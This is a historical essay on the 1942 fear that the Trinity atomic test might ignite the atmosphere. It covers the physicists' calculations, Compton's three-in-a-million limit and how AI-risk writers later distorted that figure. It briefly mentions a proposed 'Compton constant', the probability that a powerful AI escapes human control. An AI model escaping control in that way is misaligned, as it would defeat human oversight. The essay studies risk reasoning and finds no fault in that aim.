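# How writers on AI risk have used the story that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere

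## The 1942 worry, the calculation and the Trinity test

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In the summer of 1942, a few of its physicists asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the planet. They calculated that it could not. On 16 July 1945 the project exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

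People have retold the episode ever since, and from about 2000 it became popular with writers on dangerous technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI). Some cite it as an example of scientists checking a danger properly, others as an example of scientists gambling with everyone's life. Much of that disagreement depends on details such as how sure the physicists were, what they had calculated, and when.

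Those details come mostly from a few papers of the 1940s and from participants' later recollections. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior administrators, wrote notes on the test the day after it. Edward Teller, the physicist who first raised the worry, discussed it in a letter of October 1945. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at the Los Alamos laboratory, published an article on the question in March 1946, and later that year Teller and two colleagues finished a technical report, LA-602. The philosopher David Hawkins wrote the laboratory's official history in 1946 and 1947. The recollections range from Arthur Compton's 1956 memoir to an interview Bethe gave in 1991. None of the early papers dates from 1942, so the account of how the worry arose comes almost entirely from participants' memories.

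### The summer of 1942

J. Robert Oppenheimer took charge of bomb design in June 1942, and late that month he met a group of theorists at the University of California, Berkeley. Hawkins (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, lists nine people at the meeting, including Teller, Bethe, Robert Serber and Emil Konopinski, and records that they spent a good part of it discussing an idea of Teller's. Teller wanted to use the heat of a fission bomb, which gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, to make light nuclei fuse, or join together, in a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. This was the "Super", the forerunner of the hydrogen bomb. Physicists asking whether a bomb could ignite deuterium could easily go on to ask the same about the light nuclei in the surrounding air. Hawkins does not mention that question in his account of the meeting. He discusses the atmosphere in a separate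 passage and dates the physicists' discussion of it only to "the early period of the project".

Bethe gave the fullest first-hand account of the scene. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by Horgan, includes the transcript of an interview he did at Bethe's home in 1991. As Bethe told it, Teller came into the office one day and asked what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb went off in it, since two nitrogen nuclei could collide, turn into oxygen and carbon, and release a lot of energy. Oppenheimer "got quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Teller was soon convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he got back.

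Serber (1992), in *The Los Alamos Primer*, remembered it much the same way. Teller raised the question, Bethe did the calculation, and it was a live question "only for a few hours". But Serber's account of Compton's part differs. He says Oppenheimer made the mistake of mentioning it to Compton on the telephone, and Compton did not keep quiet about it. It somehow got into a document that went to Washington, where every so often somebody noticed it and sent the question back down. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus and following Compton's own account, says Oppenheimer telephoned first and then took the train to Michigan, where Compton was on holiday by a lake, so Oppenheimer may have both called and made the journey.

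Ball dates the journey to July 1943 and has Oppenheimer set out from Los Alamos, but Bethe and Serber both put the episode in 1942, and the project did not choose the Los Alamos site until November of that year. Ball also finds it odd that Compton seemed to connect the visit with the discovery of fusion, which physicists had known about for years, and suggests that Compton meant the realisation that fusion could power a bomb. That was the subject at Berkeley in 1942, which makes the earlier date even more likely. Neither Hawkins's history nor LA-602 contains any figure like the limit of about three in a million that Pearl Buck later attributed to Compton.

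According to Ball, Bethe said in 1982 that he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation and "didn't believe it from the first minute". Nobody seems to have written down which assumptions he meant, but there are two hints. Bethe told Horgan that he had looked at whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other at all, since nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other. Serber recalled that Teller, in his first calculations on deuterium that summer, had worked out how hot the fusion energy would make the gas but had forgotten that hot gas radiates its energy away. Radiation is also what stops the reaction in the later calculation for air.

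Later accounts tend to shorten the time Bethe needed. *The Los Alamos Primer* (Spivey, 2023), an article in the Los Alamos laboratory's magazine, quotes a present-day physicist there who has Bethe coming back "an hour later" with the word "rubbish". A quick first answer is plausible, but work on the problem continued. Bethe himself praised Teller for later putting Konopinski, "a very good calculator", on it at Los Alamos, and Hawkins writes that the possibility received "the most careful attention". In a comment printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, suspects that by 1991 Bethe was sick of the subject and played down both the effort and the lingering concern. Most likely, Bethe's estimate removed the alarm within a day or so, but the physicists still thought the question worth a proper calculation.

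### Energy in, energy out

"Ignition" here means a self-sustaining fusion reaction, not ordinary burning. Two nuclei fuse only if they hit each other hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion, so the gas must be extremely hot. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air has to gain more energy from fusion than it loses. The physicists therefore compared the rates of energy gain and loss at every temperature. If gain exceeded loss at some temperature, the air had an ignition point. Otherwise, any reaction would die out, however hot the air was at the start.

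LA-602, whose title is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, sets out that comparison. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller took the reaction between two nitrogen nuclei as the one most to be feared, because oxygen and the rare gases in air are much more stable. The energy gained per nucleus per second is

½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, v is their relative speed, and Q is the energy that each reaction releases. The angle brackets stand for an average over the range of speeds at a given temperature.

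Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, so in the more pessimistic of two versions they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse. This gave a target area of about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). For Q they used 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) for every reaction, although some of the possible reactions release less. With those values the gain is 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond for each nucleus, where T is the temperature expressed as an energy in MeV. One MeV corresponds to nearly 12 billion degrees.

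Air this hot consists of bare nuclei and loose electrons, and it loses energy through radiation. The nuclei pass energy to the electrons, which radiate whenever a nucleus deflects them. This radiation is called *bremsstrahlung*, German for "braking radiation". Air is transparent to it, so the energy leaves the hot region and does not help sustain the reaction.

The physicists called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor". It is very large at lower temperatures but falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. At that point, even with every assumption chosen to make ignition more likely, the air radiates away about 1.6 times as much energy as fusion adds. The safety factor is a ratio of energies and cannot be converted into a probability that the world would end. But 1.6 is a small margin for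 a calculation with so many unmeasured quantities, and the physicists called the decline to that value "disquieting" in their abstract.

Hawkins gives a larger safety factor, 60 at three MeV. He does not name the calculation behind it, and it is for a different temperature, so the two figures need not conflict.

The small margin mattered less than it seems because no bomb could get the air anywhere near that hot. Bethe (1946) put the air or water around an atomic bomb at roughly a million degrees, about a hundred thousand times cooler than the danger point. For water at 20 million degrees, the temperature in the middle of an ordinary star, he found that even the likeliest reactions fell short of replacing the radiated heat by a factor of at least 10²⁶. (The online reprint has lost the superscript and gives 1,026.)

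The size of the region that had to be heated was a further obstacle. The fastest particles from nitrogen fusion travel about 57 metres through air before losing their energy, so a smaller hot region would lose energy to the air around it. Heating a ball of air of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about a million kilograms of bomb material, and in practice far more, because the physicists estimated that at most one per cent of a fission bomb's energy could go into such heating. Wellerstein (2012), in *James B. Conant on Trinity (1945)*, puts the plutonium in the Trinity bomb at 6.2 kilograms, and his figures imply that about one kilogram of it fissioned.

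Even if a bomb were big enough to heat that much air, the hot region would lose energy through the inverse Compton effect. Radiation strikes fast electrons on its way out of a large hot region and takes energy from them, so the loss grows as the region grows. Serber recalled that Bethe had raised this effect in the summer of 1942 as an objection to Teller's deuterium scheme. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the opening of LA-602's abstract, which says that a self-propagating chain is not "likely to be started". A few lines later, the physicists add the inverse Compton effect and rule out a chain reaction in air altogether. They also considered hydrogen, because a great explosion could raise clouds of steam from the sea, and concluded that it would not add significantly to the energy from nitrogen.

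The three physicists still had doubts. They saw a "distant" chance that some less simple mode of burning might sustain itself. They also pointed out that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres could still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence was limited, they called further work "highly desirable". Their doubts were partly about weapons vastly larger than the Trinity bomb, the kind Teller hoped to build, and partly about whether they had thought of everything, which a bigger safety factor would not have settled.

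Others did the further work. According to Wellerstein's comment in Horgan, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit in 1951 to have his group redo the calculation from first principles before the first hydrogen bomb test, and the conclusion stood. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory turned the problem round and asked what it would take to succeed. Their answer was an ocean with twenty times its real share of deuterium and an explosion of about 20 million megatons. (Wellerstein's comment has 200 million, apparently a slip.)

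### What the physicists had before the test

Writers who retell the story often treat LA-602 as the paper that cleared the bomb for testing. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), for example, dates the published findings to about six months before Trinity. The usual citation dates the report to 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the test. A notice from IFPAN, the physics institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences, gives April 1946, also after the test, but the more precise August date is probably right. According to Nautilus, the report stayed secret until 1973.

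It is less clear what the physicists had written down by July 1945. Sources cite an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, but it is uncertain whether a copy survives. Hawkins discusses the atmosphere in his account of what the laboratory knew when it opened in the spring of 1943, which suggests that the physicists had the main result by then. But he was writing in 1946 and 1947, about the time of LA-602, and may have drawn on later work. He concluded that "science and common sense" had assured the impossibility of igniting the air, but he left open what he called a "philosophic possibility" that some unknown process could destroy the earth.

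Bethe told Horgan that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test. Teller was less definite in his letter of 31 October 1945 to the physicist Enrico Fermi. He wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of the Super igniting the atmosphere, and that the risks had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was arguing for the Super and had a motive to let the old uncertainty look large beside the new one. But he was also one of the people who had done the work, and three and a half months after Trinity he did not describe the earlier argument as conclusive.

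### Fermi's wager and the flash

In the best-known story about the eve of the test, Fermi offered to take bets from his fellow scientists on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if it did, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, told the story in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), and Isegoria's *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb* (2025) reprints long extracts from the memoir. Groves was "a bit annoyed" at the time, but later decided that the talk had calmed people's nerves and that Fermi had meant it to. In the 1991 interview, Bethe also said that Fermi did not believe in the danger and made the offer to relieve the tension. Bethe thought that "maybe a few people" took the bet.

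Both of these are memories, but Conant's notes, dated 17 July 1945 and reprinted by Wellerstein, support them on the tone. Conant wrote that a few minutes before the explosion people had "jokingly referred to" a transformation of the atmosphere, though he does not name Fermi. He separately describes a more ordinary betting pool on the size of the explosion, which nobody knew in advance. Guesses ranged from zero to 18,000 tons of TNT, with perhaps one at 50,000.

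The same notes contain the only record from the time of someone being afraid. Conant had expected a quick bright flash. Instead, the light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds, and his "instantaneous reaction" was that something had gone wrong and the atmospheric ignition they had joked about "had actually occurred". Then he rolled over and looked at the fireball through dark glass. Conant was an administrator who had not worked on the problem, so the passage is poor evidence of what the theorists expected. It does show that the possibility came readily to a well-informed man's mind in a moment of shock.

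Horgan asked Bethe whether he had thought about the calculation when he saw the test. Bethe said he had not, and that he had been completely certain. His one worry was that the initiator, the part that supplies neutrons to start the chain reaction, might fail, because he had had a lot to do with its design. Groves similarly wrote that in the last seconds he thought only of what he would do if the countdown reached zero and nothing happened. Bethe was speaking 46 years after the event, and Wellerstein's suspicion about him applies here too. But he was already confident in his March 1946 article, eight months after Trinity, where he wrote that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins" against igniting air, water or earth.

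Bethe wrote that article because people outside the project were asking about the danger. According to JF Ptak Science Books (2019), Senator Richard Russell told Groves at a 1945 Senate hearing that the papers had quoted scientists who thought many atomic bombs together might turn the world into "a new star". Groves brusquely dismissed the idea. By March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a physicist about to win the Nobel Prize, had written to Bethe about the navy's planned underwater test. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he feared the public would turn against science if it came out that the case for safety was flimsy. Bethe called the concern "very well taken" and wrote that a detailed study would be "absolutely essential" before any test of an improved bomb.

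Ball writes that the scientists' fears were little known before 1959. The general question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, however, had been in the newspapers since 1945. Bethe's article discussed the question at length but did not mention that the bomb's designers had asked it in 1942.

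## How a limit of three in a million became a calculated chance

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck told the public that the bomb's designers had worried about igniting the air. Her article, "The bomb – the end of the world?", appeared in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, and Inside Science reprints long passages of it. Buck recounted a conversation with Arthur Compton about the day Oppenheimer told him of this worry. She also supplied the story's best-known number, three in a million.

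According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if calculation had shown that the chance of vaporising the earth was more than about three in a million. She added that calculation "proved the figures slightly less" than this limit, and that the project continued. Much of the later confusion comes from retellings that kept the calculated chance and dropped the limit.

Buck put many of Compton's remarks in quotation marks, but she paraphrased the figure. Even the direct quotations are loose. In one, Compton calls hydrogen nuclei "unstable", which is odd for a physicist, because an ordinary hydrogen nucleus is about as stable as anything known. He presumably meant that hydrogen releases energy when it fuses. Either Compton was simplifying for a novelist or Buck was writing from memory, and neither is a good basis for an exact probability.

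Compton had already told the story in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. The anti-nuclear campaigner LaForge quotes two of Compton's remarks in the opinion piece *Trinity Bomb Test*, one of them by way of the philosopher Toby Ord. In one, Compton says that the bombs must never be made unless the theorists reached "a firm and reliable conclusion" that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea. In the other, he says that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to "run a chance" of ending mankind. Buck's article has the second remark almost word for word, so either Compton repeated it from memory or Buck took it from his book.

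Neither line contains a number, and together they set a stricter standard than Buck's, because saying the bombs "could not" ignite the air rules out even a chance of three in a million. The two accounts might still be compatible if Buck asked how firm a conclusion had to be and Compton answered with a number for what he had previously expressed in words. But in that case he came up with the number about seventeen years after the event, so it is weak evidence of how he reasoned in 1942.

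The "slightly less" is the hardest part to believe. It would be quite a coincidence if Compton had set a limit in advance and a calculation had then come out just below it. A result that close to the limit also fits badly with Bethe's statement in 1946 that existing bombs were safe by enormous margins.

### Dudley and Bethe in the *Bulletin*

Buck's figure caused no controversy in 1959. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, revived it in November 1975 in "The Ultimate Catastrophe", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Dudley described a runaway reaction that would burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans and melt the planet to its core. He wanted someone to redo the old calculations on a modern computer.

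Dudley took the figure from Buck. Bethe, in his reply, quoted Dudley as writing of "a probability of slightly less than three parts in a million". That wording already presents the figure as a probability the physicists had found, rather than as a limit.

In an answer published in 1976, Bethe wrote that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." According to Horgan, Bethe also wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Bethe agreed with Dudley that there must not be a nuclear war, but he thought the case against one was good enough without a false argument.

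Dudley replied, conceding some points and raising new possibilities, including a reaction between ordinary hydrogen nuclei in the ocean. The *Bulletin*'s editor then closed the correspondence, joking that another reply from Bethe might set off a chain reaction the magazine could not contain. He also pointed out that Dudley's new reaction needs temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun.

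Meanwhile, an official at the Energy Research and Development Administration, the federal agency then responsible for nuclear weapons research, had asked the Livermore laboratory for its view. The laboratory's director replied in December 1975 with *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). He was scornful about Dudley's grasp of physics, but his staff had redone the calculations, again choosing assumptions that favoured ignition.

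For the air, they imagined a 375-megaton bomb releasing its energy in a small fraction of a microsecond, and let nitrogen nuclei fuse as if each presented five times its real target area. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. For the sea, they used a 500-megaton source and water with more than a hundred times its actual share of deuterium. After the initial heat had faded, fusion in the water added another 0.006 per cent. Even a sea of pure heavy water, in which deuterium replaces all the ordinary hydrogen, did not sustain a reaction.

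The laboratory also checked a more complex kind of burning, in which particles from one fusion reaction trigger the next. Those chains died out too, because the particles slowed down quickly and side reactions absorbed them. By then physicists had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had to guess. Batzel concluded that ignition was "completely impossible", and his percentages, like the safety factor in LA-602, are not probabilities.

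### Could anyone have calculated the figure?

The physicist Adrian Kent raised that difficulty in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), which he first released in 2000 during an argument over whether particle colliders might destroy the earth. He treated the bomb as the first case of its kind, and found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced three in a million. He pointed out that LA-602 contains no estimate of the chance of catastrophe and no results from which anyone could derive one.

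The report's central graph supports him because it shows no probability. Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* describes it as a plot of the energy gained from nitrogen fusion and the energy lost as radiation against temperature.

LA-602 dates from after the Trinity test, so Compton could have got his figure from an earlier calculation. But Bethe's 1942 check would not have given the odds of destroying the planet either. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton never saw that check or Konopinski's much better calculations, which would mean Compton had no calculation to work from.

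Kent nonetheless thought that Compton probably did hold the limit. If Buck had misunderstood him, Compton could easily have corrected her, and he had reason to, because the article left him open to the charge of gambling with humanity's future. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a 2023 survey of five such cases, reaches the same conclusion. It adds that Compton lived for three years after the article appeared and was still giving lectures in the month before he died.

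This argument is weaker than it looks. Kent himself says that nobody made a fuss in 1959, so Compton had no accusation to answer. Compton may not have thought it worth correcting a Sunday magazine over a figure that Buck had introduced with "approximately". The stricter wording of his memoir also counts against the limit. Still, three in a million is an odd number for a novelist to invent, and Compton most likely said something like it to her. It is much more doubtful that he had any such number in mind in 1942.

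Bethe's explanations of the figure changed over the years. In 1976 he blamed Buck's misunderstanding. In 1991 he said that the question had still been "spooking" Compton when he gave the interview. When Kent asked him about it through an intermediary in April 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Bethe was not present at the conversation with Buck, so all of these are guesses. But he always maintained that the figure did not come from the physicists' calculations.

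### What "impossible" meant

Bethe's reply to Dudley can be read as a claim about nature. Batzel's letter mentions the tiny probability that any one pair of nitrogen nuclei will overcome their mutual repulsion, but a fireball contains so many nuclei that these chances average out to a steady rate of fusion. That rate is either high enough to sustain a reaction or too low. If the Trinity test were repeated a million times, the atmosphere would therefore survive every test, rather than igniting in three of them. On this reading Bethe was right, and the Livermore calculations support him.

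His reply can also be read as a claim about what the physicists were entitled to believe before the test. People can reasonably be unsure about something already settled, such as which way up a coin has landed under someone's hand. So the risk relative to knowledge, meaning the chance of an event given what people know at the time, can be above zero even when the event is physically impossible. Compton's limit makes sense only as a limit on this kind of risk. To meet it, the physicists would have had to be so sure of their argument that they would expect to be wrong at most about three times in a million cases where they felt equally sure.

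They had good grounds for confidence. No existing bomb could bring the air anywhere near the danger point, so the conclusion could still hold even if the details contained large mistakes. Batzel also pointed out that stars contain nitrogen at high temperatures and have had billions of years to react, yet nobody had seen signs that nitrogen burns far more readily than theory predicts. Hawkins had made a rougher version of this argument in his laboratory history, citing the general stability of matter in the universe.

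There is also evidence that not everyone felt certain. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, discussed the episode with Hawkins for his book *The Doomsday Machine*. In a passage reproduced in the 2018 blog post *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction*, Hawkins tells him that before Trinity the physicists never confirmed by calculation that the chance was zero. Hawkins says that even if they had, the experimentalists among them would have known that a calculation can contain errors or leave something out. Ellsberg adds that Fermi did not share Bethe's view that ignition was impossible.

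According to the same post, Fermi said that ignition would be a miracle and put the chance of a miracle at about ten per cent. That remark reached Ellsberg through another source and sounds much like Fermi's joke about taking bets, so it is poor evidence of what Fermi believed. Hawkins is a better witness, because he had researched the laboratory's history while its staff were still there, and his remark to Ellsberg fits the "philosophic possibility" he had left open in the 1940s. In his comment printed by Horgan, Wellerstein does not accept all of Ellsberg's argument, but he thinks Ellsberg shows well that the physicists of the time could not dismiss the idea of ignition as easily as Bethe later suggested.

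Bethe's own language varied too. According to Time magazine, he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that it "seems extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea. He may have been allowing for bombs that nobody had built yet. When Kent asked him about the figure of three in a million, he called it "far, far too large", though he also said that LA-602 did not allow any meaningful statement about probabilities. His objection to the figure's size makes more sense if he was thinking about how much doubt was reasonable.

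The reply to Dudley is best taken as a correct statement about physics. It does not settle how sure the physicists could justifiably have been in July 1945. They could probably have justified putting the chance of the simple reaction they had analysed far below one in 333,000. It is harder to say that they could have justified so low a figure for the chance that they had overlooked something, and no calculation of energy gains and losses could have produced that figure.

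### From three in a million to one in three million

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the figure to new readers in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a *Wired* essay urging people to give up developing some dangerous technologies. Joy writes that a calculation by Teller raised the alarm and a "revised calculation" then reduced the danger to three in a million. He mentions neither Compton and his limit nor Buck's "slightly less". His wording also implies that Teller's first calculation gave a larger probability, but there is no evidence that it did. Joy adds that Teller says he later ruled out ignition entirely, which leaves the impression that the test went ahead with a known three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world.

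The number itself changed next, in a note to Horgan's 2015 article. The note summarised Buck as reporting that Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds were "slightly less" than one in three million. Horgan repeated the figure in 2023. The slip is easy to make, since "three in one million" and "one in three million" contain the same words in a different order.

The wrong figure spread further in 2025, after the physicist Max Tegmark and his co-authors proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The Guardian's report in May 2025 and PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* both gave Compton's odds as one in three million. The PC Gamer sentence has so much in common with Horgan's summary, including the approval of the test and the words "slightly less",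 that the error probably came from Horgan's article, directly or through other reports.

| Year | Where the wording comes from | Wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Compton's memoir, quoted by LaForge | "a firm and reliable conclusion" | A condition for building the bomb, with no number |
| 1959 | Buck, quoted by Inside Science | "more than approximately three in one million" | Compton's limit for stopping |
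| 1975 | Dudley, as Bethe quoted him | "slightly less than three parts in a million" | A calculated chance |
| 2000 | Joy | "a three-in-a-million chance" | A calculated chance |
| 2015 | Horgan | "one in three million" | Odds that Compton calculated |
| 2025 | PC Gamer | "slightly less than one in three million" | Odds that Compton declared |

Three in a million is about one in 333,000. One in three million is a ninth of that, so the 2025 version makes Compton's limit nine times as strict as it was in Buck's account. AI Impacts calculated the expected deaths by multiplying Buck's figure by the world population of 1945, about 2.3 billion, and got roughly 7,000. The same calculation with one in three million gives fewer than 800.

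Compton's role changed along with the number. In Buck's article, Compton decides whether to "proceed with the project", and Buck does not name who did the calculation. In Horgan's summary, Compton does the calculation himself and then approves the Trinity test. But Bethe and Konopinski worked on the problem, and Groves had authority over the test. Kent otherwise reports Buck carefully, but he also has Compton deciding about "the bomb tests". If Compton ever applied a limit, it would more naturally have been during his talk with Oppenheimer in 1942, when the bomb was still a theoretical design, than just before the test three years later.

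Other accounts, including Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* and AI Impacts, treat three in a million as a limit. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, a forum post, lowers the limit to zero. It cites Buck for the claim that Compton wanted all work on the bomb to stop if there were "even the slightest chance" of catastrophe. Compton wrote something similar in his memoir, but Buck's figure of three in a million allowed for a slight chance.

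## What else changes when the story is retold

On 30 May 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, posted a question to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. In *Igniting the atmosphere ref* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he wrote that he had looked for a reputable reference for the "oft-repeated story" about the Manhattan Project and could not find one. Instead he had five assertions: that Fermi suggested an atomic bomb might ignite the air; that Teller suggested this about a fusion bomb; that someone put the odds at three in a million; that Bethe proved ignition impossible before the test; and that Konopinski proved it impossible after the test.

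### Checking the five assertions

Bethe and Serber both remembered Teller raising the worry in 1942. Fermi did not raise it, and people probably attached his name to it because his wager on the eve of the test is the most memorable scene in the story.

The assertion about Teller names him correctly but gets the bomb wrong. Teller had been thinking about a fusion bomb, but he asked what an ordinary fission bomb would do to the air. The two questions are easy to mix up because his October 1945 letter to Fermi did discuss whether a fusion bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The mistake matters because Trinity was a fission test. If the physicists had worried only about fusion bombs, nobody would have been taking a chance with the atmosphere there.

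Yudkowsky wrote "(how? who?)" after the figure of three in a million. Pearl Buck attributed that figure to Compton as the highest risk he would accept, and no surviving calculation produces it.

The assertions about Bethe and Konopinski are both partly right, though they seem to contradict each other. Bethe made his estimate three years before the test, but "incredibly unlikely" is not quite a proof. Konopinski was an author of LA-602, dated August 1946, but he had worked on the problem at Los Alamos during the war. LA-602 doesn't quite prove impossibility either, since it concludes only that it is "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread. Wellerstein quotes its last lines, where this conclusion appears, on his blog Restricted Data.

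The list members did not settle the matter. Spike Jones recommended Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. He also imagined the physicists finishing their calculations at the last minute and announcing that the end of humanity was highly unlikely. Nothing in the participants' accounts supports that scene. In *Re* (2001), Yudkowsky replied that he did not own the book and asked again who had done the calculations and whether they came before or after the first test.

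The best answer came the next day from Clark (2001), who wrote in *Re* that Teller had raised the possibility of igniting the atmosphere and that Bethe had shown it to be extremely unlikely rather than impossible. He too had heard the figure of three in a million, but could not remember where.

In the message *Re*, Lewis (2001) quoted another member's recollection of a conversation with the physicist Emilio Segrè. In this version, Oppenheimer ordered Segrè and Bruno Rossi to do an accurate calculation, and they found that Fermi had already done his own. That would mean Fermi had checked the danger himself, but the account is thirdhand. It also mentions neutron density, which matters inside a fission bomb but is irrelevant to a comparison of fusion energy with radiation, so Segrè may have been describing some other calculation.

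On 4 June, Yudkowsky (2001) reported in *Fwd* that Jordan Dimov, a member of a related mailing list called SL4, had found LA-602 on the Los Alamos library's website. So at least some people who worried about AI had the main technical source by 2001, and anyone on the list could read it. However, Yudkowsky introduced it as "Teller's original paper". A reader who takes this 1946 report for the original calculation will wrongly conclude that the physicists tested the bomb before they checked the danger.

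### Moving the disproof to after the test

Jason Matheny told the story this way, probably between 2019 and 2021, when he directed CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. CSET reproduces his version from the news site Axios. He says that some Manhattan Project physicists feared the test could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and that "by one account" Fermi thought the probability was "as high as 10%". According to him, nobody did the calculations showing why ignition was impossible until after the test. He concludes that "we should do better", and that people should assess the risks of technologies such as AI in missile warning, or gene editing of pandemic pathogens, before using them.

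His opening statement is correct, and "by one account" is a fair caveat for the ten per cent figure. The claim about the calculations is wrong, because Bethe had made his estimate by the end of 1942, and both Bethe and Hawkins describe further work before the test.

Matheny contrasts assessing a risk beforehand with assessing it "after the fact", but the physicists did assess this one beforehand, even if imperfectly. His advice may well be good, but the episode is an example of people following it. Reading the word "impossible" strictly would not change this. It could make his account more accurate, since Hawkins told Ellsberg that the physicists never confirmed before Trinity that the chance was zero, and the later calculations were certainly better. But on that reading LA-602 does not count as proof either, given how it ends, and the proof would have to wait for the work of the 1950s or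 1970s.

The error most likely comes from the date of LA-602, the only detailed calculation from the 1940s that most writers can find. Wellerstein thinks the physicists' reasoning before Trinity was probably similar, but he isn't sure it was exactly the same. He also wonders whether Percy Bridgman's letter of March 1946, about the navy's underwater test, prompted them to write the report, though he has no direct evidence beyond the timing. If he is right, the date shows when outsiders began asking for a written argument, but it is little evidence of when the physicists had one.

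Some retellings make the opposite mistake and date the same document too early. One, on an internet forum, says Teller and Konopinski announced their findings six months before the test. That makes the physicists look more careful than they were, because it gives them a finished report, with its deliberately pessimistic assumptions, in time for the decision. Matheny's order of events makes them look much more reckless. Both versions seem to assume that there was only one calculation, made either before or after the test. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, published in 2023, avoids the problem by leaving out LA-602. It describes Fermi's "mischievous" bet and adds that Bethe had already calculated that such an inferno was "almost certainly impossible".

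### Fermi's ten per cent

In July 2025 LaForge wrote that on the day of the test Fermi "privately" put the chance of global ruin at "about ten percent". He does not mention that Fermi might have been joking.

The quoted words match the remark about a ten per cent chance of a miracle in the post *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction*, which takes it from Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). Ellsberg was quoting an earlier source, which the post does not name. Matheny's "by one account" probably refers to the same passage.

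Ellsberg took the remark seriously, and he explained why in a podcast interview in September 2018, transcribed in *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He says that the scientists "knew they were gambling". According to him, Fermi understood that the calculations made ignition extremely unlikely, but as an experimental physicist he also knew that such calculations are unreliable because they assume that the model is right. There was a good possibility that the theorists had overlooked some important interaction, and Ellsberg says Fermi put the probability of that at ten per cent.

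The chance of having overlooked something differs from the chance of destroying the world, because an overlooked effect might be too small to matter or might make ignition harder. Ellsberg starts with the chance of an oversight and within a few sentences discusses the "hair raising" idea of taking a ten per cent chance with all life on earth. The quotation does not support this shift, because in it Fermi talks about the chance of a miracle and never mentions errors in the model.

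Ellsberg's best support comes from Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. The designers expected at most about five megatons and got fifteen, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing to the explosion. Ellsberg calls this exactly the kind of effect that Fermi had feared. The mistake shows that first-rate weapons physicists could miss an important reaction, but it is weaker evidence about Trinity. A threefold error there would have made no difference, because the bomb fell short of the temperatures of concern in LA-602 by a factor of many thousands.

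Ten per cent was also probably a stock joke of Fermi's. *Where is everybody?* (Jones, 1985), a letter to the magazine *Physics Today*, collects memories of a lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. Teller recalled that on the way there Fermi asked him how likely it was that within ten years they would have clear evidence of a material object moving faster than light. Teller said one in a million. Fermi said this was much too low and that the probability was more like ten per cent, which Teller called "the well-known figure for a Fermi miracle".

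Faster-than-light travel would overturn relativity, and Fermi can hardly have thought it had a one in ten chance of arriving by 1960. If he gave the same number for the burning of the atmosphere, we can learn very little about either from it. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Enrico Fermi* quotes him as defining a miracle as anything with a probability below 20 per cent, which looks like a variation on the same joke.

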